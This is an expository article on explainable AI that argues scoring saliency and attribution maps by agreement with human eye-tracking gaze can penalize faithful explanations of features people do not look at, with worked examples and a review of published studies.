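# How scoring explanations by agreement with human gaze penalizes valid features that people do not look at

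## What gaze agreement measures and what a faithful explanation reports

Explainable artificial intelligence is machine learning research that tries to show why a model gave a particular output. Most current models are neural networks with millions or billions of learned parameters, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from those numbers. Researchers have therefore built methods that highlight the parts of the input on which a decision depended. One way to judge these methods is to record where people look when they do the same task, and to prefer explanations that highlight the same places. Critics object that a model may reach correct answers from parts of the input that people hardly look at, in which case an accurate explanation would score badly.

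### Attributions

An attribution, or saliency map, gives each part of an input a number for its importance to the model's output. For example, if a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, an attribution for the output "negative" on the sentence "The acting was truly dreadful" might give 0.70 to "dreadful" and nothing to "The". For an image, the parts are pixels or small patches, and the numbers usually appear as a heat map over the picture. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran a standard image classifier on a photograph of several sheep, and the classifier reported a cow. The heat map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. The researchers suspected that the training data held few black sheep.

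Methods for producing attributions fall into a few families. The simplest reads out the attention weights of a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. These weights determine how much information from each word is mixed into the others. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if each input changed slightly, and a common variant, Gradient×Input, multiplies that figure by the input's value. Grad-CAM, designed for image models, weights the patterns detected in a late layer by their gradients and adds them into a coarse heat map. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it among the units that contributed, until it reaches the input. RISE covers random parts of the image many times and records how the output responds, so it needs no access to the inside of the network.

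### From eye movements to a score

A reader's eyes rest on one spot for a moment, which is called a fixation, and then jump to the next. Readers take in information during fixations, but they do not fixate every word. *Individual differences in word skipping during reading in English as L2* (Esteve, Perea and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure of about one word in three skipped on a first reading.

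Researchers build a reference for text by adding up the fixations on each word. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, used webcam recordings of people searching a paragraph for the answer to a question. They summed all fixations on a word, including later returns to it, into a total reading time. They then divided this by the reader's time on the whole text, so that slow readers would not count for more than fast ones, and averaged the resulting share, called the relative fixation duration, over readers. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) also treats fixation duration as a stand-in for a word's importance to readers, in this case people reading language model responses.

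Gaze data for an image starts as a set of points where people looked. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced each point with a Gaussian, a round bump that fades towards its edges. Its standard deviation was one degree of visual angle, about a centimetre on a screen 60 cm away. The bumps add up to a smooth fixation map, which has the same form as a saliency map, so the two can be compared pixel by pixel.

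Gaze agreement is the similarity between the two records, and the usual measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient. If *a* is the attribution, *g* the gaze record, and a bar marks the average over all *n* words or pixels, then

$$r=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)(g_i-\bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i-\bar g)^2}}$$

The top of the fraction grows when the same words lie above average in both records. The bottom removes the effect of scale, so that *r* runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Invented numbers for the film review show the calculation:

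| Word | Attribution | Total reading time | Relative fixation duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.00 | 0 ms | 0.000 |
| acting | 0.15 | 220 ms | 0.275 |
| was | 0.05 | 80 ms | 0.100 |
| truly | 0.10 | 200 ms | 0.250 |
| dreadful | 0.70 | 300 ms | 0.375 |

Pearson's coefficient is 0.79. It is below 1 because the attribution puts most of its weight on one word, while the reader's time is spread more evenly. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks instead of values, and it is exactly 1 because both columns put the five words in the same order. The choice of coefficient can matter, but it often does not. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022), in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, calculated both for a range of models and two reading tasks, and found that neither the coefficients nor the ranking of the models changed much.

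The formula does not include the model's behaviour. Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, tested a dummy "explanation" that places a bright blob in the centre of every picture, regardless of the model. On 50 photographs, its average correlation with gaze maps was 0.35, against 0.28 for Grad-CAM. The scores varied a lot from image to image, so the gap means little. But a method that does not use the model can evidently score about as well as Grad-CAM on this measure, since photographs in such collections tend to have their subject in the middle.

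### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard terms for this problem, faithfulness and plausibility, come from language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. Liu et al. and Xu-Darme et al. both treat gaze agreement as a measure of plausibility.

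An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will produce plausible reasons for a model's decisions, but they may not be the model's actual reasons. Conversely, Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that a correct explanation of a biased model will probably look implausible.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights were irrelevant to the model. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in a test of faithfulness, because people who could recognise the model's real reasons would not need the explanation.

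Jacovi and Goldberg add two cautions about attributions. Any explanation simplifies the model and so leaves something out, which means faithfulness is better judged by degree than as a yes-or-no property. Heat maps also rest on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. In "not good", neither word carries the negative meaning alone, so any division of the credit between them is partly arbitrary.

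### Deletion and insertion tests

If human judgement is excluded, the remaining option is to experiment on the model. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed deletion and insertion tests for this purpose, which remove or add parts of the input in the order that the attribution ranks them.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "goldfish" with a probability of 0.9. In the deletion test, the researcher ranks all pixels by their attribution, paints over them in steps from most to least important, and records the model's new probability after each step. Liu and colleagues used 100 steps of one per cent each. If the attribution map ranks the pixels that the prediction depends on highest, the probability falls early. For example, it might be 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 after the removal of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the image, which gives an average of 0.25. A poor map might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.7,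 0.4 and 0, with an average of 0.56, so a lower average is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or heavily blurred image and adds the most important pixels first. With a good map the probability rises early, so a higher average is better.

In symbols, with *p* for the model's probability of the class, *x* for the image and *Q* for the set of fractions tested,

$$\text{Deletion}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}p(x\text{ without its top }q)\qquad \text{Insertion}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}p(\text{only the top }q\text{ of }x)$$

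Researchers often report these averages as the area under a curve, and some subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get a single number, as in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026). For text, the equivalents are comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's confidence when the words ranked highest by the attribution are removed, and sufficiency, the drop when only those words are kept. A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness and a small sufficiency drop.

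The weakness of all these tests is that they feed the model unnatural inputs. A classifier trained on whole photographs was never trained on a goldfish with a third of its pixels painted grey, so its output may change because the picture is strange and not because the missing pixels mattered. Petsiuk and colleagues themselves noted that a classifier may label an oval patch pasted onto a plain canvas as a balloon.

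Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use a deliberately simple case to explain the problem. A model learns to label single words as positive or negative, and the test replaces the word with a placeholder that never occurred in training. Because the model learned nothing about the placeholder, its response depends largely on accidents such as the random starting values of its parameters, and these accidents affect every score in the test.

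In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 images, varying only what replaced the deleted pixels (black, the average colour, noise and so on). The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. They also proved that this happens even for a linear model, where Gradient×Input is among the best possible methods when zeros replace the pixels, and the plain gradient takes its place when uniform noise does. Insertion rankings were steadier, but for a bad reason: about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was still far from natural.

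Maps can also be optimized for a high score. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) searched directly for the maps with the best insertion scores and got fragmented, noisy ones that scored higher than those from every ordinary method. When they switched off the internal channels that had supported the original prediction, about 80 per cent of the insertion score remained in the two convolutional networks they probed, so the networks were reaching the same output through other channels.

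Text models have the same problem. One response is a softer test that blanks each word at random, with a probability that depends on its attribution score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) showed that this test favours methods whose scores are large overall, because the test then keeps more of the text. The paper's version, tested on Llama and Mistral models, keeps the same expected share of words for every method.

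*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists other repairs, including ROAR, which retrains the model on the damaged inputs, and ROAD, which fills the gaps with estimated content. However, retraining produces a new model, which may depend on different features than the original. Hase and colleagues instead include damaged inputs in the original training, which lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. This helps only people who train the model themselves. For everyone else, a faithfulness score is moderate evidence, and it is stronger when several ways of filling the gaps give the same result.

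### Where people look, what people use and what the model uses

An eye tracker records where people look but does not directly record what they use to reach their answer. Esteve and colleagues note that readers fixate long, rare and unpredictable words for longer, so part of a word's reading time reflects how hard it is to process rather than how much it matters to the task. People also take in words they skip. In a dissertation that combined eye tracking with recordings of brain activity, Milligan found that readers can precisely identify a skipped word while still looking at the word before it.

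Human rationales, the words that people mark as the reason for an answer, offer a rough check on the gap. In a webcam study, Brandl and colleagues tried to recover the marked words from reading times alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they reached about 0.6 in English and Spanish and 0.7 in German. Gaze therefore carried information about the rationale but left out a good deal of it, though the imprecision of webcams accounts for some of the shortfall.

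Only experiments on the model can establish which features it uses. A valid feature predicts the correct answer on the kind of data where the model is used. A shortcut predicts the answer in the training data but fails when conditions change. For example, if most training photographs of cows show a pasture, a model may learn to predict "cow" when it detects grass, and will then miss a cow on a beach. A non-human feature is a pattern that a model uses but that people do not look at, notice or understand.

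A feature is a shortcut if it predicts well in training but fails in later use, and it is non-human if people overlook it. A feature can have both properties, either one or neither. Non-robustness is a separate property, meaning that a tiny, deliberate change to the input can reverse the feature. The body of a goldfish is a valid feature that people look at. A famous director's name in a film review also attracts the reader's eye, but it is a shortcut if the training reviews happened to praise that director's films and later ones do not. The grass around a cow, if viewers pass over it, is both non-human and a shortcut. People can also overlook a feature that keeps predicting correctly wherever the model is used, such as, hypothetically, a texture in the goldfish's scales too fine for a viewer to notice. Gaze agreement falls equally whether an attribution reports the grass or the texture,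 although only relying on the grass is a fault in the model.

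## Why a gaze score can mark down a correct explanation

The case against scoring explanations by gaze has four steps:

1. A model can reach correct answers by using features in places where people do not look.
2. A faithful explanation of that model gives weight to those features.
3. Gaze agreement falls when an attribution puts weight where people did not look.
4. A faithful explanation can therefore score lower than an unfaithful one that leaves those features out, and researchers who choose methods by gaze agreement will tend to choose humanlike explanations over accurate ones.

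Step 2 follows from the meaning of faithfulness, provided that the explanation can express the feature at all. An attribution records only where a feature is. If a model recognizes goldfish by a fine texture in the scales, and viewers look at the same scales for other reasons, the attribution matches gaze and the score does not fall. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit in *Beyond Local Inspection* with models that diagnose heart conditions from electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity. Doctors recognize some of these conditions by the shape of a wave, but an attribution gives each moment of the trace a separate number and cannot represent a shape. So the objection concerns features in places that people do not look at directly. People may still notice these features. For example, a reader can take in an exclamation mark without fixating it,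 and its recorded gaze will still be zero.

Step 3 is arithmetic, though how strongly it applies depends on the measure of agreement. Step 1 needs evidence that the features are valid and that they lie outside the places where people look. There is some reason to expect such features, because developers usually train classifiers for accuracy alone. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature", and supports this with experiments on image classifiers. How often this matters in practice is still an empirical question.

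Steps 1 to 3 are enough to show the weaker claim in step 4, that a faithful explanation *can* score lower than an unfaithful one. The stronger claim, that gaze scores *tend* to favour unfaithful methods, also depends on how much weight real models put on features people do not look at, and on whether the methods with humanlike output are in fact less faithful.

### A worked example

Suppose that a classifier adds up a contribution from each word or punctuation mark in a review, and predicts "positive" if the total is above 0.5. The model is nothing more than this sum, so the list of contributions is an exact explanation. Suppose also that exclamation marks really do occur mostly in favourable reviews wherever the model is used, which makes them a valid feature. For the review "Acting superb tonight !", the invented numbers are:

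| Word or mark | Exact contribution | Share of gaze | Altered explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| superb | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| tonight | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| ! | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The altered explanation leaves out the exclamation mark and rescales the other contributions so that they again add up to 1.

The exact contributions and the gaze shares each average 0.25. In Pearson's formula, the numerator is −0.09 and the denominator is 0.152, so the correct explanation has a correlation of −0.59 with gaze. The altered explanation has a correlation of +0.74.

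Cosine similarity, another common measure, gives the same verdict. It uses Pearson's formula without subtracting the averages:

$$\cos(a,g)=\frac{\sum_i a_i g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same proportions) when no value is negative. The correct explanation scores 0.16 / (0.678 × 0.6) = 0.39, and the altered one scores 0.84.

A deletion test shows that the altered explanation is false. The full review scores 1.0. The altered explanation implies that the exclamation mark has no influence, so removing it should leave the score at 1.0, but the score drops to 0.4 and the prediction changes to "negative". The altered explanation also implies that removing "superb" would lower the score by 0.75, but the score falls by only 0.3 and the prediction stays "positive".

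The full test leads to the same conclusion. Removing items in order of their exact contributions gives scores of 1.0, 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0, which average 0.30. Removing them in the altered explanation's order gives scores that begin 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6, and the rest depend on how the researcher breaks the tie between "tonight" and the exclamation mark. The average is either 0.46 or 0.58, both worse than 0.30.

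Inputs damaged by removing words cannot distort the test here, because the model's score is a sum and removing a word changes it by the same amount whatever else is in the review. Wang and Wang (2022) make this point about linear models in general in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*. They add that the researcher has to track the model's score, not its accuracy, because a feature that supports the correct class may support a rival class just as strongly.

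Wang and Wang also built a linear model of this kind to classify images of handwritten digits. They scored its explanations with the Pointing Game, which checks whether the most important pixel falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object. They then changed the weights for the top left pixel so that it added the same large amount to every digit's score. This changed none of the classifications, so accuracy stayed at 79.51 per cent. The Pointing Game score fell from 100 per cent to zero, although the explanations were still exact.

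The experiment clearly shows that the score can drop sharply when the explanation contains no error. However, the corner pixel is not a valid feature. It raises every class equally, so it doesn't help to predict any of them, and an explanation of why the model chose 7 over 1 could reasonably leave it out. An explanation could not reasonably leave out the exclamation mark in the example above, because it does affect the answer.

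### How far the score can fall

The penalty for cosine similarity has a simple general form. Let *p* be the share of the attribution's squared magnitude that lies on features with no gaze:

$$p=\frac{\sum_{i:\,g_i=0}a_i^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}$$

Features without gaze add nothing to the top of the cosine fraction, because each product there contains a zero. Only the set *F* of fixated features remains. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is never larger than the product of the two lists' lengths, where length means the square root of the summed squares. Therefore

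$$\sum_{i\in F}a_i g_i\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_{i\in F}a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i\in F}g_i^2}\;=\;\sqrt{1-p}\;\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

and dividing by the two lengths on the right gives

$$\cos(a,g)\le\sqrt{1-p}$$

An attribution reaches this limit only if its weights on the fixated features are exactly proportional to gaze, because the cosine is √(1 − *p*) times the cosine for those features alone. Even perfect agreement on the fixated features therefore cannot raise the score above the limit.

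In the next table, the film review model's reliance on the exclamation mark varies, and the other contributions stay fixed. The attribution is exact in every row.

| Contribution of "!" | *p* | Highest possible cosine | Actual cosine | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.61 | −0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.39 | −0.59 |

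Relying slightly on unfixated features lowers cosine similarity only a little, because squaring shrinks small weights. The objection therefore applies mainly when a model depends heavily on such features.

Real gaze data rarely contain exact zeros, because researchers blur fixations and average across people. If the skipped features hold a small share *q* of the squared gaze, the limit becomes √((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)) + √(*pq*). When *q* is 1%, the limit in the last row rises from 0.47 to 0.55.

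The limit does not apply to Pearson's coefficient, which does not change when a constant is added to all values. An attribution equal to gaze plus a constant would correlate perfectly with gaze, even though it puts weight on every skipped word. Weight on a skipped word lowers the coefficient when it is high relative to the rest of the attribution. If the correlation is positive and a skipped word has at least average weight, any further weight on that word reduces the score.

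Other measures treat misplaced weight differently. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii et al., 2016) compares eight measures for scoring predictions of where people will look. One of them, Pearson's coefficient, penalizes putting weight where people did not look as much as leaving it out where they did, so you can't tell from a low score which of the two happened. A faithful explanation of an unusual model can therefore get the same score as a poor explanation that misses half the object.

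The SIM measure adds up the overlap between two maps and penalizes extra weight less than missing weight. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well the map separates fixated from unfixated places, and it mostly ignores extra weight if the values are low. Both measures still score the correct explanation in the film review below the altered one. The correct explanation has a SIM of 0.40, against 0.65 for the altered one. Its AUC is 0, the worst possible, because it ranks the only unfixated item highest, while the altered explanation gets 0.83. The choice of measure can reduce the penalty when a model makes light use of features that people skip, but it does little when the model relies on them heavily.

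At the other extreme, a method could ignore the model and return the gaze map. It would get a perfect score on every model, including one that answers at random. Wang and Wang describe a less extreme case, an edge detector, which outlines objects without using any model and would do well on the Pointing Game. The central blob that Xu-Darme and colleagues tested was a real instance of the problem. Ordinary explanation methods don't use gaze data, so they cannot copy it. But many have adjustable settings, and researchers who tune those settings for gaze agreement move the output towards the gaze map whether or not the model relies on the regions people look at.

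### The objection in the literature

Most published versions of the objection concern human ratings, labels, boxes around objects, or assumptions about what a good explanation looks like, rather than eye tracking. They also apply to gaze because these standards, like a gaze record, come from people and are independent of the model.

Ilyas and colleagues criticize explanation methods with a built-in "prior", an assumption about how an explanation should look, such as that highlighted regions should be smooth. They argue that these methods hide features that are "'meaningful' and predictive to standard models". In their view, producing explanations that are both faithful and meaningful to people also requires attending to how the model is trained. Selecting methods by a gaze score imposes a similar prior, even though the score is not part of the method itself.

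Jacovi and Goldberg exclude both human judgement and reference answers supplied by people from tests of faithfulness. A faithful explanation has to account for a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, but a reference answer reflects what people think the model should have done. Gaze has the same problem, because the gaze map for a photograph of a goldfish stays the same whether the model answers "goldfish" or "teapot". If it answers "teapot", an explanation that matches the gaze map may well be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They think a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that situation.

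Wang and Wang ask when a human standard would rank explanations correctly. It does so if the model works in a way that people find sensible, because faithful explanations then score well and unfaithful ones score badly. If the model works in a way that people find strange, a faithful explanation scores badly, while an unfaithful one could get any score. A high score is therefore good evidence of faithfulness only for someone who already knows that the model is humanlike, which is often what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

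In one experiment, researchers took an untrained VGG-16 image network and altered each photograph, by an amount too small to see, so that the network would give the right label. Its accuracy rose from 0.1 to 99.96 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for a trained VGG-16 on ordinary photographs. The Grad-CAM heat maps for the untrained network looked much less sensible than those for the trained one. A person judging by appearance would blame Grad-CAM, but the heat maps ought to differ because the two networks reach their answers in very different ways. The case is artificial because the researchers planted the invisible cue themselves, and they had no independent proof that the untrained network's heat maps were faithful.

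They conclude that "it is those implausible explanations that are really useful", because such explanations may expose a strange mechanism inside the model. A developer learns little from an explanation that matches expectations, while a surprising but faithful one can reveal a shortcut or a valid feature that nobody had considered. But a faulty method also produces surprising explanations, and Wang and Wang accept that no existing technique can directly establish whether an explanation of a deep network is faithful. In their own deletion test on VGG-16, removing pixels at random lowered the network's score faster at first than removing those that Grad-CAM ranked highest, apparently because scattered holes disrupt the network more than one solid patch. So outside simple cases like the film review, it is hard to prove that an explanation with a low gaze score was correct.

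*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit their users. Persuasion can be harmless. For example, cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10 makes it readable, with a known loss of faithfulness. But if researchers evaluate methods with people who understand the task poorly, the evaluation will "reward similarity to the faulty user model". Herman predicts, without experiments, that as journals and conferences favour top-scoring methods and other researchers imitate them, the field will drift unintentionally towards explanations that fit human expectations. Herman recommends producing and testing the descriptive explanation first, then adapting it for users in a separate step.

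Human expectations can also lead people to accept a wrong explanation. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a form of confirmation bias in which a researcher accepts a heat map as correct because it highlights the object the researcher would have used, even if the network was using something else. The paper still considers human evaluation useful for debugging.

Researchers who work with gaze accept much of this. Liu and colleagues call it an assumption that a good explanation correlates with human attention. Brandl and colleagues, who ranked explanation methods by their agreement with webcam gaze data, write that a faithful explanation need not match human annotations, because people and models can solve the same task in different ways. They also cite earlier work in which closer alignment with gaze did not bring higher faithfulness. The dispute is therefore mainly about how often the penalty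 occurs and what the score is good for despite it.

### Comparing methods and comparing models

A gaze score depends on the model as well as the explanation method. Nauta and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, found warnings in several of the papers they reviewed that the quality of a heat map reflects the classifier and its training data as well as the algorithm that drew the map. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, also notes that an unreasonable-looking explanation can indicate a fault in either the model or the explanation method. The meaning of a difference in scores therefore depends on whether the researcher held the model or the method fixed.

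If the explanation method is fixed and faithful, a difference in scores reflects a difference between the models. In the table of film review models, for example, the attributions are all exact, and the scores fall as the models rely more on the exclamation mark. Wang and Wang's pair of digit classifiers is another example. In such comparisons, a gaze score is a reasonable measure of how humanlike a model's choice of features is. But a more humanlike model is not necessarily better, since Wang and Wang's classifiers were equally accurate.

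The objection applies when the model is fixed, because any difference in scores then comes from the explanation methods. The more humanlike explanation may be better, or it may just leave out what people do not look at. Wang and Wang say we should attribute a mismatch with human expectations to the model, not the explanation, but that holds only if we know the explanation is faithful.

As a counterexample, Gumpfer and colleagues applied 13 attribution methods to the same four heart models and compared the results with the parts of the trace that doctors should inspect under clinical guidelines. To detect ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, doctors look at a nearly flat stretch called the ST segment. A version of LRP put 4.6 per cent of its weight there, compared with 38.1 per cent for a random attribution. A variant that uses the sign of the input but not its size put 63.8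 per cent there. Because the model and the recordings were the same, the model cannot account for the gap.

The likely cause is how the methods calculate weight. Several multiply a gradient by the input or compare the input with a baseline, so they give more weight to tall spikes in the trace and less to flat stretches, whatever the model is doing. For two other conditions, where the guidelines point to the tallest part of the heartbeat, the same LRP version put 94 and 97 per cent of its weight on that part. A human standard helped to uncover this bias, which counts in favour of such standards. But the researchers did not test faithfulness, and they say explicitly that a high score does not prove it, since a method could highlight the guideline region even if the model ignored it.

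Jin, Li and Hamarneh build a general argument on the same distinction in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023). ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) They compare an explanation method to a telescope, which should show what is there, not what the astronomer expected. If developers keep the method fixed and train the model until its explanations look more human, the model may learn better features, but the explanation method is no better. If they keep the model fixed and choose the method with the most humanlike output, the model makes the same errors, and the explanations for those errors become more convincing.

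Jin and colleagues also prove a result about people who use a model's advice. In a simple version, the model is right a fraction *A* of the time and the person a fraction *H*. The person accepts the advice in a fraction *k* of cases, and does so equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. The accuracy of the pair is then

$$kA+(1-k)H$$

which always lies between *A* and *H*. With *A* at 0.9 and *H* at 0.8, no level of trust takes the pair above 0.9. Better-looking explanations raise *k*, but the pair can beat its stronger member only if the explanations look more convincing when the model is right than when it is wrong. Choosing a method for its average agreement with people does nothing to ensure that.

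Researchers often score explanations by plausibility, meaning how well they agree with a human standard. Jin and colleagues cite a review of papers that introduced new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, the most popular of twelve criteria. These figures cover all human standards, including boxes and marked words, not just gaze.

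Gumpfer and colleagues point out that if all 13 methods had highlighted the same region outside the guidelines, their comparison on a fixed model could not have shown whether the model relied on that region or the methods shared a bias.

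## Why some researchers score explanations against human gaze

To measure plausibility, researchers need a record of what people consider important. They usually use human rationales, the words that annotators mark as important, but these are slow to collect and depend on the annotation guidelines. For example, an annotator told to mark the shortest phrase that answers a question will mark fewer words than one told to mark everything relevant. Brandl and colleagues argue that recording gaze avoids a separate annotation step, because a device tracks people's eyes while they do the task. Laboratory eye tracking costs at least as much as annotation, but webcams are much cheaper.

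Recording gaze also doesn't require people to know how they reach their decisions. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues, 2023) points out that people asked to mark the relevant part of a picture may outline the object that defines the category and leave out the background that helped them recognize it.

Another argument is that people may lose trust in a classifier that uses image areas that make no sense to them, even if it performs no worse. Müller and colleagues therefore consider similarity to human attention a relevant measure of quality. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, regard plausibility as no less important than faithfulness, and think an explanation can give users valuable insights without being strictly faithful. But an explanation could also win people's trust by hiding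 the areas that look odd to them.

A mismatch with a human map can also be a sign that a model relies on a shortcut. Müller and colleagues describe a skin disease classifier that responded to the presence of lips, hair or fingernails instead of the condition of the skin. Comparison with human maps can expose such a shortcut even if nobody suspected it. But an unfaithful explanation that left out the fingernails would have hidden it.

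### Webcam gaze compared with human rationales

Brandl and colleagues tested whether gaze recorded by webcam could replace rationales for ranking explanation methods. They used recordings of 126 people reading in English, 51 in Spanish and 19 in German. Each person saw a question and then a paragraph, typically 80 to 100 words long, that contained the answer. The rationale was the answer itself, which crowdworkers had marked and which averaged two or three words.

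The researchers trained four multilingual language models (mBERT, distil-mBERT, XLMR and XLMR-L) to find the answers, separately for each language, for 12 combinations of model and language. For each combination, they computed attributions with five methods: first-layer attention weights, last-layer attention weights, attention rollout (which combines attention weights across layers), Gradient×Input and LRP. They then measured how much of the human evidence, reading time or the marked answer, fell on the words each method ranked highest, and ordered the methods by the result.

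The ranking by gaze correlated significantly with the ranking by rationales in 9 of the 12 cases, with Spearman coefficients from 0.52 to 0.97. The researchers conclude that gaze could be an alternative way to build large, cheap evaluation sets, though webcam data cannot yet fully replace good rationales.

This is decent evidence that gaze can often replace rationales, but it doesn't show that either ranking reflects faithfulness, because rationales, like gaze, measure plausibility. In the film review example, a person asked to mark the reason for a positive verdict would probably choose "superb", which readers also look at. The rationale and the gaze record would agree, but both would leave out the exclamation mark.

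Some indirect evidence links agreement with humans to faithfulness. Gradient-based methods, which earlier work had found more faithful than raw attention, ranked well when compared with rationales. LRP also picked out the answer better than gaze did, scoring between 0.67 and 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. The attention methods mostly scored below 0.65.

But the task makes this agreement likely. The models had to output the same words that the annotators had marked, and the researchers removed the passages that a model answered badly, so a faithful explanation of the remaining predictions should highlight the answer. A sentiment classifier, by contrast, outputs a label that could depend on anything in the text.

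Rankings by gaze and by human rationales differed most clearly on first-layer attention, which tended to rank higher by gaze. It is an odd method to favour, because attention weights computed before the later layers have determined the answer reveal little about why the model selected one phrase over another.

One possible reason is that reading times depend heavily on the words themselves. In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) predicted reading times in five languages from each layer of language models. Early layers predicted measures of a reader's first pass over a word well, such as the length of the first fixation. For total reading time, the measure that Brandl and colleagues used, a better predictor was surprisal, a simpler measure that is high when a word is unexpected in its context. The best predictor varied a lot between languages.

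Other factors that had little to do with importance also affected the gaze data. People who spent longer on a text were more likely to answer wrongly, so long reading times may partly reflect confusion. Gaze also matched the answer less well when the answer came late in the paragraph, perhaps because people look at everything before the answer and stop reading once they find it.

The equipment added noise. The tracking software's average accuracy was 31 per cent for the English readers and 39 per cent for the German ones. In a control group of ten people using the same laptop under the same lighting, accuracy ranged from 11 to 70 per cent. The four who wore glasses averaged 20 per cent, and the other six averaged 54 per cent.

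### Predicting human maps

Recording gaze for every picture in a large test set is impractical, so Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *HSI*, built a "human saliency imitator", a neural network that predicts where people would look.

The researchers first showed that instructions affect where people look. Twenty people looked freely at 160 photographs and later typed explanations of why a given label fitted the object in each one. Their gaze was more focused during the explanation task, and they looked at things unrelated to the object more often during free viewing. The researchers therefore used the explanation task for their benchmark, with 62 people in all.

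The benchmark uses gaze data from only 47 of the 62 participants, an exploratory group whose gaze ranged over more of the object's features. People who looked this way tended to write better explanations, as rated by two data scientists (a correlation of 0.48). The reference map therefore shows where people with one viewing style looked while writing an explanation, which differs from where people look when they recognize an object.

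The imitator learned first from a large collection of free-viewing data and then from the new benchmark. Its maps had an average correlation of 0.88 with the human maps on photographs held back from training. A version that never received the label did almost as well, which suggests the network had mostly learned to find the main object.

Yang and colleagues then used the imitator to score three explanation methods for a standard image classifier on photographs without gaze recordings. The score was the mean absolute error, the average difference in brightness between the two maps at each pixel:

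| Method | Mean absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| RISE | 0.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 |
| Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that highlights edges | 0.89 |

This error depends on both how bright a map is overall and where its peaks are, so a different measure might change the order. The researchers leave that comparison to later work.

They say the benchmark measures how close explanations are to human maps, on the assumption that a good explanation method picks out features as people do. Critics dispute that assumption. The imitator's map, like a gaze map, stays the same whichever classifier the researcher wants to explain. Yang and colleagues note that Grad-CAM and RISE highlighted some "abnormal regions which are off-center". These regions may be faults in the methods or places the classifier used, and the score penalizes them in either case.

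### Scoring the model instead of the explanation

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Explanation Alignment*, use agreement with people to judge models. They fix the explanation method, score each explanation against a region that people consider relevant, and average over the *N* images in a dataset:

$$\text{Explanation alignment}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i$$

Here *A* is either the Pointing Game result (1 for a hit, 0 for a miss) or the overlap between the two regions divided by the total area they cover. The human regions are boxes and outlines rather than gaze maps, but the same reasoning applies. Bang and colleagues present the average as a measure of how often a model decides for the right reasons.

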